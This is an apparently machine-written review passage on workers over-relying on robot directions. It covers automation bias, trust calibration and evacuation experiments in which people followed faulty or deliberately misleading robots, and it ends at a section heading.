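# Over-reliance on robot instructions in shared physical work

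## How robots direct people at work, and what trust and over-reliance mean

Over-reliance on robot instructions means following a robot when it is wrong and a check could have shown the error. It can arise wherever people and robots share a workspace or a task and the robot's output guides what the person does next. In a warehouse, for example, mobile robots might carry shelving between the aisles and the packing stations. One robot stops at the mouth of an aisle and turns on a green lamp. A worker who has learned that green means clear steps in to fetch a carton. The aisle was clear on several hundred earlier trips, but this time a forklift is backing out from behind a stack of pallets, where the robot's scanner cannot reach. The worker could have seen the forklift by leaning forward and looking left.

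The green lamp is a direction, which here means anything a robot says, shows or does that tells a person what to do next or that something is safe. Directions include commands, but many of the cues that steer people near robots are ones the designers never meant to send.

### The machines and their signals

*Human–robot interaction* (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024), a report for the EU agency Eurofound, follows the international standard in defining a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in at least two axes, that moves within its surroundings with some autonomy to do a task. Conventional industrial robots mostly work inside cages, but this section is about robots that work outside them.

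Collaborative robots, or cobots, are usually arms that limit their own force so that they can work near people without a fence. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace. Mobile robots carry shelves, parts and medicines. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Humanoids are the newest type, and the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments of humanoids quadrupled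 in 2026, but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

None of these counts shows how many people take directions from a robot. The closest figure is older and comes from a spring 2022 survey of about 27,000 EU workers, which Riso and Adascalitei analysed. Around 3% said they used robots that interact with them. Researchers distinguish coexistence (robot and worker share a space but no task), cooperation (they share a goal but do separate parts of the work) and collaboration (they work on the same object at the same time, as when both lift a heavy part). According to EU-OSHA, most cobots in use are still at the coexistence end of this range, so a typical direction today is a simple one about space or sequence, such as "the way is free", "this part is ready" or "take the next item from here".

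Robots give these directions explicitly through speech and screens, and through lights in a code that the worker has to learn. Directions given through movement are harder to identify. When a mobile robot parks a shelf in front of a picker, its arrival determines what the picker handles next. When a robot arm holds out a screwdriver, anyone who has worked beside another person understands the gesture as "take this now".

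A robot arm's stillness is also a cue, and probably the most dangerous one. The arm may have finished or be waiting for a part, or a safety function may have halted it. EU-OSHA describes a method called monitored standstill, in which the arm stops when someone enters its space but stays powered, then restarts automatically once the person leaves. The control system monitors the arm to prevent it from restarting early, so a worker has good reason to reach in. An arm paused between two steps of its program looks the same but lacks this protection.

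### How a direction goes wrong without showing it

The green lamp depends on a chain of steps that can each fail in different ways, starting with the sensors. A laser scanner measures distances along lines of sight, so it gets no readings from behind the pallets, and careless software may treat a missing reading as empty space. Dust, moisture, wear and electromagnetic interference can also degrade the readings, and EU-OSHA lists all four as sources of failure.

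Software then places the readings on a map and looks up the next step in a task plan. If somebody has moved a rack or swapped two bins, the software can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate readings. Often a learned model must also interpret the scene, for instance to tell a person from a trolley. The model returns a best guess even for scenes unlike anything in its training, and a guess at 55% confidence can light the same lamp as a guess at 99%. The last step is to turn the result into a signal, which the worker may misunderstand. For example, the engineer may have used green to mean "the robot's route is clear", while the worker takes it to mean "my route is clear".

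All of these faults end in an ordinary green lamp. An error message would at least prompt a second look.

Robots with learned control can also mistime their help. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the cause of this fault in vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and a written command and output arm movements. The models were trained on demonstrations in which one person assembled something at a table while another steered the robot arm with a hand controller, passing tools and parts at the right moments. Nobody tells the trained arm when to help, so it has to detect from the images when the person is ready.

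The model predicts a chunk of 16 small steps from an image, carries out some of them, and only then uses a fresh image. Training pairs each image with the 16 steps that followed it in the demonstration, which cover about 1.6 seconds. Half a second before the person puts out a hand, they are still busy and the robot should wait, but the 16 steps paired with that image include the arm setting off. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage. From such pairs, the model learns to sometimes start the handover before the person is ready. It keeps sampling new chunks while it waits, and occasionally one of them starts the arm moving. Small false starts also carry the arm from its resting place into positions that the training data hardly cover, and from there it tends to complete the handover.

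When the robot arm carried out 12 steps between observations, it made 7 premature handovers (± 4) in five minutes beside a person who sat still. Each 12-step chunk lasted about 0.8 seconds at the speed the team used, so five minutes contained about 375 chunks. Fewer than one chunk in fifty led to a premature handover, but the person still received a wrong cue more than once a minute.

Xu and colleagues then added a correction they call steering. The software generates several candidate chunks, prefers those that keep the arm near its usual waiting positions, and pulls the arm back when it drifts. Premature handovers fell to zero, but the arm responded more slowly when the person was ready (0.40 seconds against 0.29). The comparison of premature handovers rests on only two runs of each version. In a separate trial, 16 volunteers assembled a toy-sized radio with the steered 12-step arm and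 with an unsteered one that looked again after every 4 steps. The steered arm finished sooner and needed fewer resets, but it bumped hands more often (0.5 times per person against 0.06), which Xu and colleagues attribute to the longer gap between looks.

An early start is a bad direction because it looks just like a timely one. The arm comes forward smoothly with the screwdriver, and the natural response is to reach for it, perhaps with the other hand still under a half-fastened part. The experiments recorded what the arm did but did not test whether people obeyed the false cue, so they identify a source of wrong directions but not how often workers follow them. They also used a light tabletop arm. A factory cobot with a heavier tool would have the same leakage if engineers trained it the same way, and a bump would be more serious.

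### Why the worker ends up as the check

In most arrangements, the person standing next to the robot has to catch these errors. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including the job of watching the automation. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster and on more information than the operator. The operator cannot check its decisions as they come, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

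Part of her answer was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She had noticed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. The green lamp and the early handover break her rule more plainly, because the wrong signal takes the same form as the right one.

In the same paper, she argued that if a computer instructs an operator who merely passes the instruction on to the machinery, the computer might as well drive a device more reliable than the operator. People who follow advice also react more slowly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking.

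This carries over only partly to a warehouse. Her "impossible task" fits directions that rest on a calculation the worker cannot repeat, such as which of forty shelves to serve first. But a worker can see whether a forklift is coming out of an aisle. Workers can check directions that depend on things they can see, but they may stop doing so after hundreds of trips.

### Trust, reliance and the errors they lead to

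Trust is the belief that a robot will serve one's goals when something is at stake. Reliance is acting on the robot's direction, whatever one believes about it. Everyday speech often doesn't separate the two. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of earlier research, prefer to call trust an attitude, and they describe a sequence in which beliefs about the machine lead to trust, then to intention, then to behaviour. A packer who thinks the shelf robot is stupid, but takes each item from wherever its light points because the quota leaves no time to question it, relies on the robot without trusting it. Lee and See name workload, self-confidence and shortage of time among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance.

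A person over-relies on a robot when they follow a wrong instruction that they could have checked and found to be wrong. If no check was possible, or there was no time for one, the fault lies with the design of the work rather than the worker's judgement.

A person overtrusts a robot when they underestimate how likely it is to err, how bad the result would be, or both, according to a definition cited in *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that grew out of a robotics workshop. For example, a cobot in a hospital laboratory might pass sample tubes to a technician. A technician who thinks the cobot cannot mix up two tubes underestimates the likelihood of an error. Another, who knows that it sometimes does but assumes that the analyser downstream will detect the mix-up, may be underestimating the harm.

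Aroyo and colleagues also separate trust in the information a robot gives from trust in its physical abilities. The technician may be right to rely on the cobot's grip but not on its labels. Lee and See make a similar point, which they call functional specificity. They argue that trust should attach to particular functions of a machine, because it can be good at one and poor at another.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a worker might not look for an approaching forklift because the robot's warning lamp is off. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong direction without verifying it or despite other evidence. For example, a picker might take an item from the bin the robot's light points to,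 even though the order slip names a different bin.

In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong recommendations for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

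Afterwards, the students estimated that the aid had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. By Lee and See's measure, which compares trust with what the machine can do, they trusted it too little, yet they still made errors by following it. Their opinion of it may have been higher during the session. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat over-reliance as an attitude that a sterner briefing would cure, since the students had already heard that the aid could be wrong. They were doing a screen task in which nobody could get hurt. A warehouse worker has more reason to check, but seldom has a second source as dependable as the students' gauges.

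Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants, usually after a long run without errors. A typical example is a technician who reads every label in the first week and none by the third month. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of experiments that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most jobs beside a robot meet these conditions. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish complacency, a passive lapse in vigilance, from overtrust, in which a person actively credits the robot with more than it can do.

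### When trust is right, and what too little reliance costs

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. On their account, high trust in an excellent robot is as well calibrated as low trust in a poor one, so high trust is not a fault in itself. Similarly, a worker who rarely checks a robot's directions is not necessarily complacent. If the robot errs once in a hundred thousand directions and the worst outcome is a carton on the wrong pallet, a worker who checks almost nothing is using their attention sensibly.

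Skitka's figures support this. Despite their errors, the students with the aid scored better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, because the aid helped them on the 88 events where it worked. The real advantage was probably larger, because the totals add up only if the students without an aid got full marks on the six wrong-recommendation events, which they could not fail.

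Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they offered. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had earlier named these patterns misuse, for over-reliance on automation, and disuse, for neglect of it. In work with robots, disuse can injure people. A worker who won't use the lifting arm keeps straining by hand, and a worker who has stopped listening to a robot's warning tone will miss it when there is real danger.

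Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a robot passes an aisle 10,000 times and a person is standing in it on ten of those passes. A detector that catches 99% of people and gives a false alarm on 2% of passes when the aisle is empty will give about 10 true warnings and 200 false ones, so a worker who ignores every warning will be right about 95% of the time. A less sensitive setting would reduce the false warnings but miss more people. Parasuraman and Riley found that designers often choose the setting without considering how rare the danger is.

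## Experiments in which people followed a robot's wrong directions

The students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong recommendations at a desk, where nobody could get hurt. Researchers have mostly staged emergencies to find out whether people would also follow a robot when their safety seemed to be at stake. An alarm gives people a reason to hurry, and an exit sign gives them something to check the robot against. But a staged fire is very different from an ordinary shift, so the results can't be applied directly to a warehouse.

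### The staged fire

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), each participant followed a robot to a meeting room, and the researchers then faked a fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The robot was brightly coloured, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. It guided half of the participants well and the other half badly, for instance by going into the wrong room and circling twice before it found the right one. The participants had not been told the real purpose of the research. Each then sat behind a closed door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article, while the team filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke until it set off the smoke alarm.

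When the participants opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot. It was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with two white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

The technology site Ubergizmo (2016) reported that the team had recruited 30 people for this part. The team excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two others stayed in the room, so a stricter count of those who followed the robot would be 26 out of 28. Only 13 of the 26 had seen the robot fail, so the group relevant to over-reliance is smaller still. If one person in five would normally refuse such a robot, all 13 people in a group that size would still follow it about one time in eighteen. Most people in the experiment followed the robot,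 but the sample is too small to show that nearly everybody would.

The 26 may also not have made a mistake. There was smoke in the hallway they had come in by, and the robot was pointing to another exit. Someone who knew nothing else about the building could reasonably have gone that way. So the main experiment doesn't clearly show over-reliance.

In a small follow-up with six more people, the robot pointed to a dark room with a couch blocking part of the doorway and no exit in sight. According to the technology site Gizmodo, two people squeezed past the couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the marked exit. Robinette, Li and colleagues note that most people did not leave safely by the way they had come in. That is true of four of the six, but only two of those four went where the robot pointed. The other two stayed beside the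 robot, which might have been just as dangerous in a real fire. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

Robinette reported in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment and the dark room from these totals leaves ten people in the other follow-up conditions, nine of whom followed the robot. In one of these conditions, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. So only an error during the emergency itself clearly reduced following, and the evidence for that comes from six people.

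### The same group's online maze

Three members of the team, Robinette, Howard and Wagner, also published an apparently opposite result in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and had them find their way out of a virtual maze laid out like an office. Although the paper came out after the staged fire, the team ran the maze experiment first, which helps explain why the results of the fire experiment surprised them.

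Each person went through two mazes and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide. The robot behaved the same way in both mazes for any one person. It led some people straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. With others it wandered and reached the exit after about 90 seconds, or it drove to a corner at least 30 seconds away from the exit and stopped there.

The team ran two versions. In the first, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus in each round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero at 90. In the second, 129 people read that there was an emergency and they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table covers the 90 people in each version who chose to use the robot in the first round and whose answers the team analysed.

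| Version | Guidance in the first maze | Chose the robot again | Said they had trusted it in the second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Direct | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Poor | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency | Direct | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency | Poor | 50% | 35% |

After poor guidance, self-reported trust fell by 53% in both versions, but participants acted on that loss of trust only in the emergency version. In the bonus version, 70% of those the robot had guided badly used it again, which was not significantly lower than the share among those it had guided well. Some of the well-guided participants stopped using the robot just because they wanted to try the maze alone. Those who kept a bad robot often said they were curious, or that its help was still better than none. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a small cash bonus is a poor substitute for danger in research on trust.

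The bonus version may be more useful for research on work, though, because most directions in a warehouse have low stakes, such as a few lost seconds or a wrong carton. The players who chose a robot they didn't trust also resemble the packer who relies on the shelf robot without trusting it.

In pilot tests, the team had tried four other kinds of failure and dropped them because participants took too long to notice a problem. One robot searched the whole maze except the place where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another nearly reached the exit and then kept driving into a wall, but participants did not realize it was stuck. A third circled a large area, and nobody could tell it was lost until it had completed a loop, which could take several minutes.

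The published figures therefore come only from failures that most people could recognise. Participants could also see from a countdown or a shrinking bonus how badly things were going. Even so, six of the people who chose the robot again in the bonus version had not realised that it had done badly the first time. The maze experiment shows how people respond to a failure they have noticed, and the pilot shows how long noticing can take. Bainbridge had this difficulty in mind when she asked for automatic systems that fail obviously.

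### Why the fire and the maze gave different results

Robinette and colleagues do not resolve the conflict. They point out that both emergencies were simulated and that nobody knows which one better reflects how people behave in a real emergency. The online players were presumably safe at home and had only instructions to act as if they were in danger.

People's responses probably depended on what they inferred from the robot's earlier failure. In the maze, the robot failed to find an exit under time pressure and then offered to do the same job again. In the staged fire, it failed to find a meeting room, then switched to a different job when an alarm went off, the one painted on its side. People may have judged the two jobs separately, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. The dark-room condition fits this explanation, since the robot made its error during the evacuation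 and only two of six people followed its directions.

The two experiments also presented the choice differently. In the maze, each player was asked whether they wanted the robot's help before the clock started. In the fire, the robot was already outside the door with its arms pointing, and anyone who wanted to ignore it had to come up with another plan while the alarm was sounding. No experiment has varied this difference on its own, so we can only guess how much it contributed. But robots at work, such as shelf robots, mostly give directions as the robot in the fire did, without first asking whether people want help.

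The results also conflict less than they seem to. In the emergency maze, half of the people whom the robot had guided badly chose it again, although most of them had just "died" or come close to it while following the robot, so over-reliance was still a problem there.

### A robot that admitted it was lost

In the staged fire, it was unclear whether following the robot was a mistake, and the maze experiment did not take place in a real building. A much larger experiment at the University of California, Merced (UC Merced) partly addressed both problems. The Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reported in December 2026 that nearly three in five people followed a robot into simulated mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes.

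*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an experiment with about 300 students. The findings appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. The students wore virtual-reality headsets and started in a copy of the laboratory they were sitting in, accurate down to a red stapler on the desk. A robot then guided them through a virtual building, took two wrong turns and acknowledged both. Next, the students faced either a simulated fire or a simulated shooting. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass.

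The robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it. It then headed past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire, and 59% followed. When the robot was off, all participants escaped or hid.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 design paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues at the same laboratory, helps in interpreting these numbers. It describes what appears to be the same simulation, or a closely related earlier version. Participants first toured a peaceful building, where the robot reminded them that they could go anywhere and then followed them for two minutes while they explored. It also told them that they could leave by any exit they could see. In the second building, the robot made its two errors before the shooting began. Other figures in the simulation fled through nearby exits in plain view, and a large whiteboard offered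 a place to hide. The robot recommended a series of poor hiding places, then led the way towards a distant exit near the gunman.

In the design, the robot tells a separate group that there is an emergency and that it will power down. If the 2026 experiment kept this arrangement, the people who all reached safety were a control group, not the people who had followed the robot a moment earlier. Their success shows that students in this simulation took the danger seriously and could work out what to do, so most of the 59% probably went wrong because of the robot.

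This is a much clearer case of over-reliance than the staged fire. The direction was wrong, and participants could have checked it by looking at the exits, at the people running through them, or at where the flames and noise were coming from. They also had two recent reasons to doubt the robot's navigation in that building.

Of the participants guided by a humanoid robot, 69% followed its wrong directions, compared with 49% of those guided by a plainer one. The overall figure is halfway between these, which suggests the groups were about equal in size. With around a hundred people in each, chance would rarely produce a gap of 20 percentage points. Participants who liked the robot were also more likely to follow it into danger. The plainer robot still led about half of its group the wrong way, so employers cannot solve the problem just by choosing a robot without a face.

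Other research suggests that a humanlike appearance can also reduce people's trust in a robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. The two findings are compatible, since people in the bonus maze could distrust a robot and still choose it.

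### Whether virtual evacuations resemble physical ones

The students at UC Merced knew they could not be burned or shot. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* directly compares virtual and physical evacuations. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers put their plan on record before collecting data. They rebuilt an earlier experiment from a physical building in virtual reality. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to guide them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of closer ones they knew.

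The researchers found that the two versions closely matched in which exit people chose, how long they took to get out and how much they trusted the robot. That makes it harder to dismiss the UC Merced result as a product of the headset. But both fires were simulated, one in a headset and the other in a building. The comparison shows that one can stand in for the other, but not whether either resembles a fire in which people believe they might die.

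### Random advice about a target

Another experiment by the UC Merced group tested whether people would give up their own judgement because a robot disagreed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried.

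A humanoid robot then gave its opinion. It had told participants that it could process images but was fallible, and had stressed that the final decision was theirs. In fact, it agreed with them in half of the rounds, chosen at random, and disagreed in the rest. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

People kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed with them and switched 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, not much better than chance.

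People whose first answer was wrong were more likely to switch than those whose first answer was right, so their own memory still had some influence on their final answers. As a result, accuracy stayed above the roughly 46% expected if both groups had switched equally often. People who kept their answer had also felt more certain of it beforehand (66 on a 100-point scale) than those who switched (49).

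Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that physical presence explains why people followed the robot in the staged fire but often stopped relying on the one in the maze, which was not physically present. A second experiment compared virtual robots that looked different and found that people trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike.

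Unlike people in the evacuations, participants in the mission had nothing to check the robot against, since the symbol was gone and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. They also did not know that the advice was random. It is reasonable for a person who is unsure to defer to a machine that they believe sees better than they do. The participants' mistake was to believe this without any evidence of how well the robot performed. Workers are in a similar position when they cannot repeat the calculation behind a robot's direction. When they can check the direction by looking, the evacuation experiments are a better guide.

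### Odd requests in a friend's house

The experiment closest to everyday life had no emergency and no apparent time pressure. In 2015, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire invited 40 people, aged 19 to 60, to a house where they were supposedly going to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so a household robot received them. It worked properly for some guests, while for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then asked each guest to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, using a password the robot supplied.

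Guests who had met the faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as the other guests. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues later sorted the guests' written explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 described taking orders without question, as if on autopilot. One of them wrote that the request seemed odd but they had followed instructions. Six expressed regret, and eight said either that they wouldn't normally behave like this or that they had complied because they were in an experiment.

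As in the bonus maze, people trusted the faulty robot less but behaved almost the same. But the robot's faults had little to do with its requests. A robot that drives the wrong way might still be right that its owner wants the letters thrown out. Some of the requests were also easy to undo, since people could take the letters back out of the bin. Pouring orange juice on the plant is a better example of over-reliance, because few people would think it good for the plant and it can't be undone.

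### Obedience to the experimenter

The most serious objection to all of these results is that people may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, rather than relying on the robot's judgement. The objection arises from the comments of the eight guests who mentioned the experiment. Salem and colleagues never asked guests about this directly, so they suspect that more than eight felt this way. Some guests brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, and some regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher who had programmed it.

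Robinette, Li and colleagues considered similar explanations for why participants followed the robot during the staged fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several: participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

Holbrook and colleagues designed their simulation with this objection in mind, and their main answer is the two minutes of free exploration. They argue that someone who has just wandered around at will, with the robot trailing behind, can't assume that the simulation requires following it. This answer is only partly convincing, because the robot also acts much like a member of the study's staff. It explains the study, tells participants where to walk and when to press the lift button, and gives them permission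 to explore.

The drone mission offers better evidence. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch to its answer, which suggests they switched at least partly because they thought it was competent. But they rated it after the mission, and may have partly been justifying what they had already done.

So obedience probably explains part of why people followed the robot, but nobody can say how much. Workers also have reason to think that somebody in charge wants them to follow a robot's directions, because their employer bought it, installed it and expects them to work with it. A worker who steps in front of a forklift at the robot's direction is in the same danger whether they did so out of obedience or trust. The difference matters when the employer looks for a remedy, because telling workers how often the robot errs won't help those who already doubt it and follow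 it anyway.

### The label, the building and the students

A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a security expert's blog post, saw another weakness in the staged fire. The reader argued that a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" was plainly not doing its main job when it led someone to a meeting room, so getting lost on the way said little about how it would do in a fire. The reader also proposed a fairer test with two emergencies, in which the robot misleads people in the first and offers to guide them in the second.

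The emergency maze comes close to that test. The robot there also carried signs identifying it as an evacuation robot, and half of the people it had failed stopped following it in the second round, which supports the reader's point. But the UC Merced robot got lost while guiding people around a building, and most of them still followed it when it then told them to in the same building. A label that overstates what a robot can do may well make people more likely to follow it, but it cannot be the only reason they do.

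Workers can also infer what a robot is for without a written label. If a warehouse robot has a green lamp to show when the way is clear, a worker who has seen it mishandle a shelf may reasonably treat signalling as a separate skill and still trust the lamp. This objection weakens the claim that participants in the staged fire were irrational, but a worker who trusts the lamp for this reason is still at risk when it is wrong.

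The buildings were also unfamiliar. Participants in the staged fire had walked in once, and the maze players had never seen the maze before, so they needed a guide more than someone who works in the building would. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit and head for the entrance they know. In the staged fire, that entrance was also the marked exit, and the robot still drew participants away from it, though the smoke may have helped. But they had used that door only once, and a picker who has left by the same door every day for three years has a much stronger habit. These experiments don't test whether a robot could override it.

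All of the UC Merced participants and most of the volunteers in the staged fire were students. Other experiments make it unlikely that the fire showed only how "a herd of college students" behaves, as one of the blog's readers wondered. The maze players had an average age of about 31, and the guests in the Hertfordshire house were as old as 60, yet many of them also went along with a robot that had just performed badly. None of these experiments included people who worked with the robot as their job and had been trained in how it fails.

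### What carries over to trained workers in a familiar place

The percentages from these experiments do not predict how many warehouse workers would follow a robot into danger. The 59% figure, for example, depends on a particular simulation and script, and on participants who had known the robot for only a few minutes. Trained workers know the building, have probably practised evacuating it and may have instructions from a supervisor on when to ignore the robot. These differences should lower the percentage, although nobody has measured by how much.

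Everyone in the UC Merced control group, which had no guidance from the robot, got to safety, so untrained students already knew what a fire drill is supposed to teach. Most of those who had a robot to follow did not use that knowledge. A course that teaches workers the right response, but never lets them practise it while a robot is directing them to do something else, may not reduce over-reliance.

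Familiarity with a workplace helps people catch some wrong directions more than others. An experienced picker knows where the exits are and which aisles the forklifts use, and can check a robot's directions against that knowledge. But knowing the building doesn't help anyone work out why a robot arm has stopped, or whether somebody swapped two bins overnight. When a robot's directions depend on facts like these, a worker with ten years' experience may be hardly better at spotting a mistake than a student on a first visit.

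The experiments were also too short for participants to learn which of a robot's directions tend to be wrong, as a worker can over months. In that time, the worker will usually also receive hundreds of correct directions. The robots in the staged fire and at UC Merced had made mistakes in front of the people who followed them a few minutes later, whereas a warehouse robot's last visible error may be weeks in the past.

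## Why people defer to a robot, and how trust changes after it errs

The people who followed a robot past a marked exit had to choose between the robot's guidance and what they could see for themselves. A picker makes a similar choice, usually with less at stake, when the order slip lists one bin and the robot's light points to another. Which one the picker follows depends on how good they think the robot is and how sure they are of themselves. Several things can change either judgement without making the robot more accurate.

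### Trust in the robot and confidence in oneself

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, describe this as a tendency for people to often do without automation when they are more confident in themselves than in it.

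This is a sensible way to choose if both judgements are accurate. Suppose that only two bins could be the right one, and that the picker and the robot make mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the robot is right with probability r and the picker with probability w, the robot alone is right with probability r(1 − w), and the picker alone with probability w(1 − r). When they disagree, the robot is therefore more likely to be right if r is greater than w.

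Now suppose the picker is right 95% of the time and the robot 90%. In 1,000 picks, the picker will be right and the robot wrong 95 times, and the reverse will happen 45 times, so the picker should go by the slip. But a picker who believes the robot is right 98% of the time will expect it to be right in 49 of every 68 disagreements, and will defer to it. Overestimating the robot's accuracy by eight percentage points therefore more than doubles the number of wrong bins the picker chooses in the 140 disagreements, from 45 to 95.

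Whether to rely on a robot depends on how serious its mistakes are as well as how often it makes them. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people played an online game set in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, players either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control. The robot earned 50 points when it delivered by itself successfully and lost 100 when it failed, while steering always earned 30. It succeeded 75% of the time, so letting it work alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. It would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. A player who thought it succeeded 90% of the time would have expected an average of 35 points and let it work alone.

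Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that players sent the robot alone on every simple delivery when their trust was high, and on about half of them even when their trust was low. Relying on the robot this often may have been reasonable, because steering it themselves took time and effort that weren't included in the score.

Effort also affects whether people rely on a machine at work. Lee and See point out that people may not turn on a machine they trust if doing so is more trouble than it is worth. But when a bin is lit, following the light takes less effort than reading the slip, so a picker may follow a robot they trust less than themselves.

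### The robot's performance

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the research published between 1996 and 2010. Ten studies reported correlations (r) between trust and another factor. Eleven experiments compared groups, and for these the team calculated d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

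| Factor | Correlation with trust (r) | Difference in experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | +0.34 (5 studies) | +0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's attributes, such as personality and humanlike form | +0.03 (5 studies) | +0.47 (8 studies) |
| Characteristics of the person | +0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |
| Team, task and surroundings | +0.11 (4 studies) | +0.47 (5 studies) |

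Performance has the largest value in both columns, but its correlation of 0.34 means that it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. With a d of 0.71, someone who used the better robot would trust their robot more than someone who used the worse one about 69% of the time. This estimate of d comes from only two experiments, although their results were almost the same.

People may still differ in how much they trust robots, despite the small overall effects for personal characteristics, because one of the two experiments found almost no effect and the other found a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues list self-confidence among the factors that researchers had hardly studied with robots, so their analysis can't confirm Lee and Moray's rule. Almost all the studies measured trust only with a questionnaire after a single interaction.

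### Blaming oneself for the disagreement

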